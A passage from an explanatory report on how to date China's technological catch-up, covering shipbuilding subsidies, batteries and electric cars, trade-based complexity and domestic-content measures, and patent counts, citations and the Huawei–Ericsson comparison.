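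Barwick and colleagues estimated how much of China's lead in shipbuilding came from subsidies. Nobody publishes the subsidies, so they had to infer them. They had quarterly records of orders and deliveries for 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014, and accounts for the Chinese yards. They assumed that each yard takes orders until one more ship would be unprofitable, which let them calculate its costs from ship prices and its output. After allowing for steel prices, equipment, location and other factors, they treated the remaining fall in Chinese costs after 2006 as a subsidy. They similarly inferred subsidies for investment and for opening new yards from how much firms invested and how many entered, given the profits they could expect. Finally, they simulated the world industry with and without the subsidies.

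Chinese shipbuilders received an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) in subsidies in 2006–2013, when the industry's revenue was about 1,360 billion yuan. More than two-thirds of the money helped new yards to open. These entry subsidies covered between half and two-thirds of the cost of opening a yard in 2006–2008, when more than 30 yards a year were opening in China and one or two a year in each rival country. Production subsidies in those years came to 14–18% of the price of a ship.

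The subsidies raised China's market share by 42% in relative terms, but the underlying shares are more informative. The model includes only China, South Korea and Japan, so China's share is whatever the other two do not hold.

| Share of the market, 2006–2013 | Without subsidies | With subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 48% | 39% |
| Japan | 23% | 20% |
| China (the remainder) | 29% | 41% |

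On these figures, China narrowly led over the whole period, but without the subsidies it would have been a distant second. About 70% of the extra Chinese output due to the subsidies replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. An analyst who uses the largest-producer test for ships is therefore dating the effect of a subsidy programme.

The inference could be wrong if something else cut Chinese yards' costs at the same time and the controls didn't account for it. Barwick and colleagues checked this by pooling the Chinese yards with Japanese and South Korean ones, which faced the same world market, and got similar results. An earlier study, summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *China's hidden shipbuilding subsidies and their impact on its industrial dominance*, found that subsidies lowered Chinese yards' costs by 13–20%. In an earlier version of Barwick and colleagues'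 paper on VoxEU, subsidies raised investment by 270% and the entry of new yards by 200%, compared with 140% and 120% in the published paper. The estimated effect on market share changed only from 40% to 42%, so it is probably the most robust estimate in the study.

### Batteries and electric cars

CATL, the largest Chinese battery maker, was founded in 2011 and says it has led the world in electric-car batteries since 2017. That gap of six years matches the shortest solar figure, and its start date is just as questionable. CATL grew out of ATL, which had made batteries for consumer electronics since 1999, and counting from that year gives 18 years.

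Dating China's leadership in batteries to 2017 is also problematic, because CATL's lead that year rested largely on a home market that foreign rivals could hardly enter. Chinese subsidies for electric cars in practice required batteries from an approved list of makers, which left out the foreign ones. The government dropped the list in 2019, but CATL stayed ahead, and its lead has lasted more than five years.

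Smoothing quarterly sales into annual totals moves the year BYD overtook the American carmaker Tesla from 2023 to 2025. On the two companies' own figures, BYD first sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in the last quarter of 2023, but it sold fewer in the next quarter. It finished 2024 about 24,000 cars behind and 2025 about 600,000 ahead. Counting plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, moves the date to 2022, because they made up about half of BYD's plug-in sales that year. BYD sold its first plug-in car in 2008, so catching up with Tesla took 14, 15 or 17 years, though the 17-year figure is provisional until 2030.

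The newest figures for China as a whole measure manufacturing capacity. China has about 80% of the world's capacity in the lithium-ion battery supply chain and 97% for anode material, one of the main ingredients, according to an International Energy Agency study described in pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026). For electric cars, REN21, a renewable-energy policy network, puts China's share of capacity at 75%. These figures show where the factories are, and they include foreign-owned ones such as Tesla's plant in Shanghai. They are a poor guide to who was selling, because battery capacity was three times what the world needed in 2024.

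Even so, Chinese carmakers have advanced a great deal since 2013, when McKinsey found that they had 8% of the world's car revenue, although China was the largest car market. McKinsey thought that profitable joint ventures with foreign carmakers had left the state-owned firms with little reason to learn. It was also doubtful about China's electric cars, because high import tariffs and subsidies for locally made cars limited competition and learning. That protection evidently didn't stop Chinese firms from learning to make electric cars that sell. The shift to electric cars probably helped, because carmakers no longer needed decades of experience with petrol engines. In Lee and Malerba's cycle, a latecomer takes the lead only after an outside change of this sort.

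### Cost, subsidy or skill

Critics commonly object that market share can rise because of low costs, government subsidies or a closed home market, without any gain in technical ability. The objection about subsidies is largely right for ships, and the one about the home market is strong for CATL in 2017.

A closed home market is easy to rule out as an explanation for solar, because China installed between 10 and 20 MW of panels in 2007 and exported more than 98% of what it made. Government support and lower costs remain possible explanations. The Commission's researchers attributed the jump in Chinese output in 2008 to heavy financial support from the government. McKinsey cites a study that found a Chinese cost advantage of 22 cents per watt, or 15–20%, due to large factories and a dense network of suppliers.

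Defenders of market share as a measure reply that producing on such a scale is a way to innovate. A firm that makes millions of cells finds ways to waste less silicon and break fewer wafers, and that is technical ability even if the product looks the same. McKinsey takes this view and classes solar panels under "efficiency-driven innovation". But it also uses an industry's shares of revenue and exports to judge how innovative it is, so its classification can't be independent evidence that market share reflects innovation. Scale can also lower costs without any learning, because a big factory spreads its fixed costs over more panels from the first day, even if it bought every machine abroad.

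If firms learn by producing, a shipyard that has built many ships should have lower costs than a similar yard with less experience. Barwick and colleagues tested whether a yard's costs fell with its own past output or with that of the whole Chinese industry. They found neither effect, and if anything costs tended to rise with past output. They did find that a yard with more ships on order can build each one more cheaply. The technology for bulk carriers and tankers is decades old, so there was probably little left to learn.

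Solar cells had much more room for improvement. In 2008, ordinary Chinese commercial cells converted 10–13% of sunlight into electricity. The best commercial-sized silicon cells now exceed 26%, according to the Australian Centre for Advanced Photovoltaics, though typical rooftop panels are less efficient. LONGi, a mass producer of panels, raised the efficiency of its best cell by 1.55 percentage points in the 16 months before its 2022 record. The world record rose only slightly more than that between 1999 and 2017.

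LONGi's rapid efficiency gains are better evidence for the reply than the cost figures are, since no subsidy or closed market can make a cell convert more light. But these gains came more than a decade after China took the lead in output in 2008, so they can't explain how it took that lead. China's best laboratory cell in 2008 was at the level of 1987. The profits and experience of mass production may well have made the later gains possible.

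## Trade data: export complexity, prices and domestic content

Analysts have to collect market shares one industry at a time, whereas customs records cover many industries at once. Countries sort their exports into the same product codes, more than 5,000 at a fine level of detail, so economists can compare whole economies over decades. In the 2000s several economists used these records to judge how advanced China's exports were, and often rated them highly. But customs officers record the full value of an exported product, including any imported parts, and those parts made up a large share of the value of Chinese electronics.

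### The income level of a country's exports

Most of these measures start from revealed comparative advantage, which shows whether a country sells more of a product than its overall exports would suggest:

revealed comparative advantage = (product's share of the country's exports) ÷ (product's share of world exports)

If phones make up 10% of a country's exports and 5% of world exports, the country's revealed comparative advantage in phones is 2. A value above 1 counts as an advantage. Like McKinsey's ratio of market share to GDP, this measure removes the effect of a country's size and measures specialisation, so it can't show which country leads an industry.

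In *What You Export Matters*, Hausmann, Hwang and Rodrik (2005) used trade data to build an index of the income level associated with a country's exports. They assigned each product the average income per head of the countries that export it, weighted by those countries' revealed comparative advantage in the product. A country's index is the average of these product values, weighted by each product's share of its exports.

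An invented world with three countries and three products shows how this works.

| | Machines ($bn) | Cars ($bn) | Shirts ($bn) | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 40 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Country B | 0 | 50 | 50 | $20,000 |
| Country C | 0 | 10 | 90 | $5,000 |

Cars are 40% of A's exports and a third of the world's, so A's revealed comparative advantage in cars is 1.2. B's is 1.5 and C's is 0.3. Averaging the three countries' incomes with these weights gives cars an income level of $30,500. Machines get $50,000, which is A's income, because only A sells them, and shirts get about $10,400. C's exports are 10% cars and 90% shirts, so their income level is 10% of $30,500 plus 90% of $10,400, or about $12,400. That is two and a half times C's actual income, because B, which is richer, sells shirts too.

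Rodrik (2006), in *What's So Special about China's Exports?*, found that China's exports in 1992 were typical of a country with more than six times its income per person. The gap later narrowed, but China's exports still resembled those of a country with three times its income. Bangladesh, which also had plenty of labour and little capital, scored about half as high as China on Rodrik's index of export sophistication. Between 1992 and 2003 China's index rose faster than those of India, South Korea and Hong Kong, though it remained below the last two.

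Rodrik credited government policies that had nurtured consumer electronics and other advanced industries. He also found that countries with a high index in 1992 grew faster over the next eleven years than others with the same starting income. The index therefore probably partly reflected China's growth prospects. It is less convincing as a measure of what Chinese firms could already do, because its ratio to China's income was highest in 1992, the earliest year in the comparison, and fell as the country developed.

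### The Economic Complexity Index

An index built from incomes is partly circular, since whatever rich countries export counts as advanced. César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann avoided this in 2009 with the Economic Complexity Index, which ranks countries by how varied and how rare their exports are, without using income. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, explain that an advanced economy makes many products that few other countries can make. Rarity alone would be misleading, because the few countries that export oil often export little else.

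The method therefore scores countries and products together:

K(c) = the sum of M(c,p) × K(p) over all products, divided by d(c)

K(p) = the sum of M(c,p) × K(c) over all countries, divided by u(p)

M(c,p) is 1 if country c has a revealed comparative advantage above 1 in product p, and 0 otherwise. A country's diversity, d(c), is the number of products in which it has such an advantage, and a product's ubiquity, u(p), is the number of countries with such an advantage in it. A country's score is the average score of its products, and a product's score is the average score of its exporters.

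The calculation starts with each country's diversity and repeats the averaging. The scores drift towards a common value, but the relative distances between countries settle down. The index is what remains after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

Economic Complexity Index = (K(c) − mean of K) ÷ standard deviation of K

(In matrix terms, the settled pattern is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue.)

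In the invented world, A has an advantage in machines and cars, B in cars and shirts, and C only in shirts.

| | Diversity | After one round | After two rounds | Final index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| Country B | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.19 |
| Country C | 1 | 1.50 | 1.63 | −1.12 |

A and B start level, with two products each. In the first round, shirts score only 1.5 because C exports them, and this lowers B's score.

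China has climbed steadily in the Economic Complexity Index, which Harvard's Growth Lab compiles. It ranked 23rd on 2015 data, ten places higher than a decade earlier, according to tralac's *New 2025 global growth projections predict China's further slowdown*. It was 18th on 2022 data, according to the Growth Lab's *Atlas of Economic Complexity 10.0 brings new data and product space design*, and 16th on 2023 data, according to Opportimes's *Singapore tops the 2023 Economic Complexity Index* (2025). In the newest edition, on 2024 data, China is outside the top five, which are Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. Its economy is still more complex than its income would predict, according to Harvard's *Vietnam and China poised to lead global growth*.

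The exact rank depends on the compiler. The Observatory of Economic Complexity, which publishes a rival version, put China 21st on 2023 data.

The index doesn't measure leadership in any one industry, so China can rank in the teens while dominating solar panels and ships. On 2022 data Hong Kong was 12th and the United States 14th, and few people would take that as a ranking of technical ability. The data cover only goods, so they leave out American software and other services. The score also can't be turned into a lag, because each edition measures countries against that year's average. A score of 1.2 in 2005 doesn't represent the same level of ability as a score of 1.2 in 2023, so the scores can't show when the leader was where China is now.

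### The same products at lower prices

Schott (2008), in *Chinese exports*, examined both what China exported and what it charged. He compared the products that China sold to the United States with those sold there by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. To measure the overlap, he took the smaller of the two export shares for each product and added these up. If computers are a fifth of China's exports and a tenth of the OECD's, they add a tenth to the overlap. Identical export mixes score 1. By this measure, China's exports were very similar to the OECD's and became more so over time.

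Within the same product category, however, Chinese goods sold for much less than the OECD's, and the discount grew even as China came to export more of the same products. Judged by price, China therefore appeared to be falling further behind the rich countries, even though its product range suggested it was catching up.

These prices are unit values, meaning the value of a shipment divided by its quantity. Rodrik had compared some for 2003:

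| Exports, US$ per unit, 2003 | China | South Korea | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and TV transmitters, TV cameras | 62 | 259 | 118 | 92 |
| Radio receivers | 7 | 39 | 84 | 69 |
| Video recorders and players | 49 | 39 | 91 | 112 |
| TV sets, monitors and projectors | 73 | 18 | 144 | 196 |
| Integrated circuits | 1.10 | 961 | 1.48 | 2.34 |

China's unit values are mostly the lowest, which suggests that it sold the simpler varieties. But the table also shows that unit values are a rough measure. South Korean chips can hardly have cost 400 times as much as Singapore's, so the Korean quantities were probably recorded in a different unit. The $18 for a South Korean television or monitor also looks wrong, and this is one of the two products for which Rodrik found Chinese goods more expensive than Korean ones.

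Even with clean data, a growing discount on Chinese exports has two explanations. Rich countries may have moved on to better varieties, leaving China further behind in quality, or Chinese factories may have become more efficient and learned to make the same variety for less. Finding out which happened would require comparing the products themselves.

A rise in unit values is also hard to interpret. Wang and Wei (2008) compared exports from different Chinese cities in *What Accounts for the Rising Sophistication of China's Exports?* and found that foreign-owned firms and processing trade, in which a factory imports parts, assembles them and exports the result, both raised unit values. A phone with a better imported screen sells for more, even if the assembler has learned nothing.

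### How much of an iPhone was Chinese

The best-known example of processing trade is the iPhone. *How the iPhone Widens the United States Trade Deficit* (Xing and Detert, 2010) breaks down the cost of the phones that China exported in 2009. Each cost about $179 to make, and assembly in China accounted for $6.50 of that, or 3.6%. American parts made up another 6%, according to the Benton Institute's *How Apple's iPhone Widens the Trade Deficit With China*, and most of the rest came from Japanese, German and South Korean companies.

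Trade statistics counted the full $179 factory cost of each iPhone as a Chinese export. Xing and Detert calculated that, counted this way, the iPhone added $1.9 billion to the American trade deficit with China. China's actual contribution was $6.50 a phone, or about $73 million in total. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, handled the assembly, so a count by ownership would credit Chinese firms with none of that work. The $179 also excludes what Apple earned from design and software.

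This kind of trade can badly distort the income index. Suppose country C in the invented world starts assembling machines from A's parts. It exports $100 billion of them, doubling its total exports, but adds only 4% of their value. With product incomes unchanged, the income level of C's exports jumps from $12,400 to $31,200. If each product counts only for the value that C added, and C's other exports are entirely its own, the figure rises to just $13,800. (Machines would also lose some of their high income once a poor country exported them, which would undo part of the jump.)

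Wang and Wei found that neither processing trade nor foreign-owned firms did much to increase the overlap between Chinese and rich-country exports. Better-educated workers and high-tech zones with tax breaks mattered more. This weakens the idea that assembly plants made China's range of exports look more advanced than it was. It doesn't show that Chinese firms made the valuable parts, though, since a city with skilled workers can start exporting laptops and still import the processors.

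### Measuring domestic content

Domestic content is the part of a product's value that the exporting country creates. Researchers can estimate it for a whole country with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry and from abroad. The usual calculation assumes that an industry uses the same proportion of imported parts in everything it makes. This assumption fails when exporters mostly assemble imported parts.

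Suppose an industry makes $100 of goods for the home market with $10 of imported parts, and $100 of goods for export with $70 of imported parts. Imported parts make up 40% of the total value, so the usual calculation puts the domestic share of the exports at 60%, when it is actually 30%.

Koopman, Wang and Wei (2008), in *How Much of Chinese Exports is Really Made In China?*, estimated the inputs used for processing exports separately from those used for the rest of each industry's output. They put the domestic content of China's exports at about 50% before the country joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and at over 60% afterwards. Domestic content was lowest in sophisticated industries such as electronic devices, where it was about 30% or less.

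Kee and Tang (2016), in *Domestic Value Added in Exports*, estimated domestic content from data on individual firms. Processing exporters suit this approach because customs records show both the materials they import and the goods they export. A firm that imports $50 of materials for every $100 of exports has a domestic content of at most about 50%. The share is lower if the Chinese materials it buys have foreign content, so Kee and Tang adjusted for this. They also accounted for firms that import materials and pass them on to other exporters.

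Kee and Tang estimate that the domestic content of all Chinese exports was 65% in 2000 and 70% in 2007. Processing exports account for the rise. *Domestic Value Added in Chinese Exports*, a 2013 draft, reports that their domestic content rose from 49% in 2000 to 58% in 2006. Over the same period, their share of total exports fell from 55% to 53%, according to Kee and Tang's 2011 slides. Together these figures imply that the domestic content of ordinary exports was already around 85%.

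The two teams agree that domestic content rose after 2000, but their estimates of the starting level differ by about 15 percentage points. Kee and Tang argue that using data on individual firms avoids errors from averaging over whole industries. If 60% domestic content marked the end of the move from imitation to leadership, China reached it after 2001 on one estimate and before 2000 on the other. The estimates are therefore much safer to use for the direction of change than for the level.

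Kee and Tang attribute the rise to individual exporters replacing imported materials with Chinese ones as the government opened up trade and investment. This is the second step in Lee's sequence, making the parts, and it was well under way for processing exporters as a group between 2000 and 2007. However, some of the new suppliers may have been foreign-owned factories in China, which are counted as domestic in this measure.

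### Moving the date in electronics

The iPhone gives a rough idea of how much the choice of measure can change the catch-up date. If catching up means accounting for half of the phone's value, China had done so by 2009 in gross exports, because customs attributed the whole phone to China. Its share by domestic content was 3.6%. *How the iPhone Widens the U.S. Trade Deficit with China* (Xing, 2020) found that Chinese companies contributed 25.4% of the value added for the iPhone X, which went on sale in late 2017. Using domestic content therefore delays the catch-up date by more than eight years, and the case is still censored because the 2017 share was below half.

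The two percentages aren't fully comparable, since the first covers assembly work done in China by a Taiwanese company and the second covers the contribution of Chinese companies. If anything, the comparison understates the progress of Chinese companies, which did none of the assembly in 2009.

For electronics as a whole, the size of the shift depends on how fast exports grow. Suppose Chinese electronics exports have just drawn level with a rival's. Koopman and colleagues' estimate suggests that 30% of the Chinese total is domestic content, and the rival's figure might be 80%. Chinese exports must then reach 2.7 times the rival's before China creates as much of the value:

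delay in years = ln(80 ÷ 30) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here g is the yearly growth in the ratio of Chinese exports to the rival's.

| Growth in the ratio, per year | Delay in catching up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 years |
| 20% | 5.4 years |
| 30% | 3.7 years |

These delays assume that domestic content stays at 30%. If it rises by two percentage points a year, the middle figure falls to just over four years. If it stays at 20%, the delay is 7.6 years. Because Chinese exports grew rapidly, even a very large error in their level had a limited effect on the date.

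### Economies, firms and product generations

Trade data are most useful for dating the broad upgrading of an economy, which takes decades and has no single end point. China, for example, rose from about 33rd in economic complexity in 2005 to 16th in 2023. Successive editions revise the data, so a move of one or two places means little, but a climb of about 17 is too large to dismiss. The rise in the domestic content of its exports after 2000 helps confirm that the change went beyond assembly.

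Trade data are much weaker evidence for a single industry, and nearly useless for one firm or one generation of a product. A customs code for phones covers both the cheapest handset and the most advanced one. When Samsung cut its lag in memory chips from two years to one, the new chips and the old ones were both still memory chips, so the export mix need not have changed. Unit values might show the difference, but a new chip's price falls so fast after launch that the average reflects timing and volume more than which firm had the better design.

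Customs records also list exports by the territory they ship from, so an analyst who counts by ownership, as above for trains, would need to know who controls each exporter as well as what it ships.

High domestic content is not a sign of leadership either. A country that exports raw cotton may create nearly all of the cotton's value, while a maker of advanced machines buys the best components from several countries. In many countries, domestic content has been falling as production spreads across borders. The measure is most informative for products that a latecomer began by assembling, because it shows how much of the work has moved to the latecomer's own suppliers. AI models can also have foreign content, such as imported chips or training on a foreign model's outputs (distillation), but customs offices don't record it.

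## Patents: counting, weighing and tracing ideas, with telecom equipment as the example

Patent records can be used to track a single firm more closely than trade data can. Every patent application lists its owner, technical field and filing date. Firms also tend to file before they have a product to sell, so patents may show a latecomer's progress earlier than market share does. But a plain count gives a trivial invention the same weight as an important one.

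### Why raw counts mislead

Applicants in China filed 1.9 million patent applications in 2025, almost four times the 489,766 from the United States, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). China's lead is much smaller in international applications, which firms file under the Patent Cooperation Treaty for inventions they think worth protecting in several countries. The *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026), published by WIPO, the United Nations agency that runs the treaty, puts the world total for 2025 at about 275,900. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade, China accounted for 73,718 of these, 1.4 times the 52,617 from the United States.

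Subsidies explain part of the difference. An inventor normally files if the patent's expected value exceeds its cost, so a subsidy mostly adds patents that are worth little. *Measuring China's Patent Quality* (Boeing and Mueller, 2019) cites a calculation that subsidies in ten Chinese provinces exceeded the fees, so an applicant could make money by filing a worthless invention. Governments also subsidised international applications. Under a programme that began in 2009, the finance ministry paid up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,600) per country for up to five countries. *China to Cancel All Patent Subsidies*, an article by the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, reports that Shanghai paid 50,000 yuan for each foreign patent obtained through the treaty.

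In 2021 the government capped patent subsidies at half of the official fees and announced that it would end them by 2025. A year later it called for cuts of at least 25 percentage points every year until then, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022). If the subsidies did end on schedule, they can't account for most of the 1.9 million applications filed in 2025. Other incentives might, such as a tax cut for high-tech firms that required them to hold patents, among other conditions.

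Minor patents are another problem. Utility models, the class for smaller improvements, made up about 47% of the patents China granted in 2025. Invention patents were only 31%, and the rest covered designs, on the figures in National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026). The 1.9 million applications don't include utility models, because WIPO counts them separately, but a Chinese total for "patents" may well include them. (WIPO's *Patents highlights* warns that American "utility patents" are invention patents, despite the name.)

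Rule changes can greatly affect the number of minor patents. South Korea stopped examining utility models in depth in 1999, and grants surged, some of them for poor inventions, until it restored the examination in 2006. But minor patents can be good evidence of learning. Jee and Hötte (2025), in *From catch-up to frontier*, found that South Korean inventors' later American patents attracted more citations when they built on domestic utility models. In Kim's terms, an industry in the creative imitation stage would be expected to produce a wave of utility models, so such a wave is not evidence of leadership.

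### Families, foreign grants and renewals

A firm that protects one invention in five countries holds five patents. Analysts group these into a patent family to avoid counting the invention five times. Those who study China often keep only the families that include a filing at the American or European patent office. Only about 1% of Chinese patents belong to such families, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026). This restriction removes most of the subsidised home filings, but it also removes nearly all other Chinese patents, so firms that invent for the Chinese market hardly appear in the data.

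A grant abroad is a stricter test than an application, since a foreign examiner has to accept the invention. However, firms seek patents mainly where they sell. *Catch-up Strategy of an Emerging Firm in an Emerging Country* (Joo, Oh and Lee, 2016) notes that Huawei made less than 2% of its sales in North America in 2009, so its American patents probably understate its ability. Grants also arrive well after the invention, so any catch-up date based on them will be late.

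Renewals can indicate how much a patent is worth to its owner. Owners must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force, and they will presumably stop when it is worth less than the fee. In China, however, subsidies covered some renewal fees until the 2021 rules excluded them, and the tax cut for high-tech firms required patents in force, so a firm could have had good reason to renew a useless patent. This measure is also slow, because an invention patent typically lasts 20 years. To find out which patents owners kept to the end, an analyst has to study inventions from two decades ago.

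### What citations measure

Most researchers judge a patent's importance by its forward citations, the later patents that cite it. *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (Poege, Harhoff and colleagues, 2019) compared this measure with estimates of monetary value. Patent families that drew on the most highly cited science averaged 10.1 citations from American patents within five years, compared with 5.1 for families that cited no science. Inventors' estimates of value were also about twice as high for the first group, but estimates based on stock market reactions were only about 26% higher. Citations seem to show which group is more valuable, but not by how much.

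Citation counts also depend heavily on which patent system the citations come from. The same families without science links averaged 5.1 citations from American patents but only 0.9 from European ones. American rules require applicants to list every relevant earlier document they know of, while in Europe the examiners do the search.

Patents tend to be cited sooner by other patents from their own country, because knowledge spreads more easily over short distances. The number of Chinese patents has grown so fast that each older one now has far more potential domestic citers, even if the newer patents are mostly worthless.

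Recent patents have had little time to attract citations. A five-year count for a patent filed in 2025 won't be complete until 2030. In slides, Boeing (2015) reports a correlation of 0.91 between three-year and five-year counts, so using three years loses little information. But at the end of 2026, even three-year counts will be complete only for patents filed by the end of 2023.

### Boeing and Mueller's quality index

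Boeing and Mueller designed an index to remove as many of these biases as possible. It covers only international applications and counts only the citations in their search reports, which examiners write under common rules. In their domestic work, American examiners make about three times as many citations per application as European examiners do, but the difference largely disappears in the international reports.

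For each technical field and year, they calculated:

quality index = (average citations per Chinese application) ÷ (average citations per non-Chinese application)

The index is based on citations counted over three years. It averages the results across fields and years, weighting each by its number of Chinese applications. A score of 100% means that Chinese applications are as good as everyone else's on this measure. Because the benchmark excludes China, the index can show China's position improving or worsening over time.

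The index has three versions. The first counts only citations from other countries, the second adds citations from other applicants in the same country, and the third also adds applicants' citations of their own earlier work.

| Year | Foreign citations only | Adding domestic citations | Adding self-citations | Chinese applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45% | 37% | 36% | 793 |
| 2003 | 39% | 35% | 32% | 1,368 |
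| 2005 | 41% | 39% | 45% | 3,321 |
| 2007 | 29% | 55% | 73% | 5,799 |
| 2008 | 30% | 76% | 112% | 6,159 |
| 2009 | 30% | 89% | 152% | 9,641 |

Chinese patent applications overtook those from the rest of the world in 2008 if quality is measured by all citations. But if only foreign citations are counted, their quality was less than a third of the rest of the world's that year, and they had fallen further behind since 2001.

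To find out which version to believe, Boeing and Mueller tested whether firms with more accumulated research spending had better patents, as they should. Their sample had 451 yearly observations from 2001 to 2009 of Chinese firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A firm with 1% more accumulated research spending scored about 0.1% higher on foreign citations. Domestic citations and self-citations had no significant relationship with research spending. When they repeated the test in Germany, which didn't subsidise patents, all three kinds of citation rose with research spending. They concluded that subsidised, low-quality applications had inflated the domestic citations in China.

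The German comparison makes this a good argument, but the Chinese sample was only about a quarter the size of the German one, so the test could have missed a modest relationship. The sample also left out Huawei, which isn't listed on a stock exchange. Huawei and ZTE together filed about a third of all Chinese international applications, so a real rise in the quality of Huawei's work would have affected the index without appearing in the test.

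Counting only foreign citations leaves out the patents most likely to cite a country's inventions, which are its own, and this could lower its index as its share of all patents grows. South Korea's figures suggest that the effect is small, since its share of international applications rose from 2% to 6% over the same period while its foreign-citation index rose from 74% to 80%. Language doesn't explain much either, as correcting for it raises China's average only from 32% to 36%. The foreign-citation index is probably the best of these measures for comparing countries, but the published figures end with 2009 applications and can't show how Chinese patents compare now.

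### Judging patents by their text

Researchers can compare the text of patents instead of using citations. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, used a language model to convert the text of each Chinese invention application from 1985 to 2019 into 768 numbers, so that patents with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then tracked each technical field's average position over time. A patent scores as important if its field later moved in its direction, after allowing for the influence of other patents.

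The average score of the important patents fell steadily. The number of breakthrough patents, those with the highest scores, kept growing, but its growth rate fell from 15–20% a year around 2000 to between a quarter and a third of that by the end of the period. Each field had more applications by then, and the fields were changing more slowly.

This method has its own home bias, because it judges a patent by the direction of later Chinese patenting. If subsidies draw thousands of applicants into a fashionable subject, the early patents on that subject will look important even if the world frontier lies elsewhere. The results also depend on the details of the model. In an earlier version of the study, Boeing and colleagues found that average importance fell between 2000 and 2010 and then rose.

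### Huawei and Ericsson

Telecom equipment is a good test of whether patents give early warning of a change in leadership. Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei in 1987, and at first it resold telephone switches imported from Hong Kong. In 1990 it decided to make its own, and it developed the first by reverse-engineering imported equipment. By 1998 it was the largest supplier of digital switches in China, but its total sales in 2000 were a fifteenth of those of Ericsson, the Swedish industry leader.

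Joo and colleagues compared the two firms' patent filings at three offices.

| Filings per year | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Huawei | 181 | 452 | 2,098 | 5,668 | 4,523 | 3,402 |
| China: Ericsson | 601 | 193 | 353 | 443 | 299 | 91 |
| United States: Huawei | 1 | 4 | 56 | 226 | 314 | 448 |
| United States: Ericsson | 890 | 616 | 489 | 231 | 288 | 230 |
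| Europe: Huawei | 3 | 28 | 85 | 563 | 647 | 627 |
| Europe: Ericsson | 871 | 766 | 521 | 618 | 658 | 378 |

Huawei passed Ericsson in patent filings in China in 2001, in the United States in 2007 and in Europe in 2008. The 2008 date is uncertain because the data come from a September 2010 edition of the database. An international application can take 30 months to reach a national office, so many of Ericsson's 2008 filings were probably still missing. Ericsson had also cut back on filings after the telecom crash of the early 2000s. If Ericsson had kept filing at its 2000 rate, Huawei would not have passed it in the United States or Europe by 2008.

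Joo and colleagues compared quality using European patents, because Chinese ones would favour Huawei. Huawei's patents received more citations on average than Ericsson's from the first year, 2000, when Huawei filed just three. The researchers warn that Huawei may have filed only its best inventions in Europe, while Ericsson filed most of its own there. They therefore date Huawei's catch-up in quality to the mid-2000s, by which time it was filing more patents.

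Boeing and Mueller's work casts doubt even on this date. They found that Huawei and ZTE received fewer foreign citations than the average Chinese applicant, whose score was itself low, and considerably more self-citations. Joo and colleagues compared total citations without counting foreign ones separately. They also found that Huawei's self-citation rate had risen almost to Ericsson's level by the late 2000s, which they take as a sign that Huawei could build on its own inventions. That may be right, but the higher rate also makes total citations a less independent measure of quality.

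Huawei and Ericsson worked in much the same fields. They scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an identical spread of patents across fields. But they rarely cited the same earlier patents, with an overlap of 0.045 compared with 0.39 for Samsung and Sony. Huawei also depended less on Ericsson's patents over time, while Ericsson hardly cited Huawei's. Joo and colleagues argue that Huawei caught up by developing different technology. The lack of citations from Ericsson could also mean that Ericsson, the industry leader, found little it needed in Huawei's patents.

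Revenue gives a later date. Huawei passed Ericsson in 2012, and in 2013 its revenue was $39.4 billion to Ericsson's $35.4 billion. But 22% of Huawei's sales in 2012 came from mobile phones, a business that Ericsson had moved into a joint venture with Sony in 2001. If the proportion was the same in 2013, Huawei's other sales were about $31 billion, less than Ericsson's total. Huawei probably took the lead in network equipment after 2013.

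Technical standards give an even later date. Firms declare the patents they believe a standard cannot work without. By most counts, Huawei had declared the most for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, by about 2019. These declarations deserve some suspicion, since firms make them about their own patents and nobody checks most of them.

| Milestone for Huawei | Year | Years from 1987 |
|---|---|---|
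| Largest supplier of digital switches in China | 1998 | 11 |
| More Chinese filings than Ericsson | 2001 | 14 |
| More citations per European patent | mid-2000s | about 18 |
| More American filings than Ericsson | 2007 | 20 |
| More European filings than Ericsson | 2008 | 21 |
| More revenue than Ericsson | 2012 | 25 |
| Most declared 5G patents, on most counts | about 2019 | about 32 |

Joo and colleagues conclude that technical catch-up tends to come before catch-up in market share, as they say it did when Samsung overtook Sony. Huawei did catch up in patents four to eleven years before it caught up in worldwide revenue. However, its share of the Chinese switch market caught up before any of the patent measures. The firm first learned to sell cheap equipment in rural areas that foreign suppliers neglected, with help from government loans and a policy of buying local products. The profits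 could then pay for research. The order therefore depends on whether leadership means leading at home or abroad, as it did for trains.

### Tracing ideas to their sources

Citations between patents show little about the science that Chinese inventors draw on. Chinese patents tend to cite research papers written in Chinese, and citation records from before 2010 are sparse. In a June 2026 study, Chen and Esposito instead looked for scientific phrases that patents share with earlier papers.

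They started with 6.7 million invention patents first filed in China and used English machine translations of the titles and abstracts. They searched these for phrases from a dictionary of 27 million scientific terms, then found every earlier paper in their database that used the same phrase. This linked 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers through 2.3 million phrases. Each phrase carries the same total weight, divided equally among the earlier papers that contain it. If 100 earlier papers use "layered oxide structure", and 40 come from China and 25 from the United States, a patent with that phrase adds 0.40 to China's total and 0.25 to America's.

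The China-produced share rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17%, and China passed it in 2021. The results held up when Chen and Esposito changed the sample:

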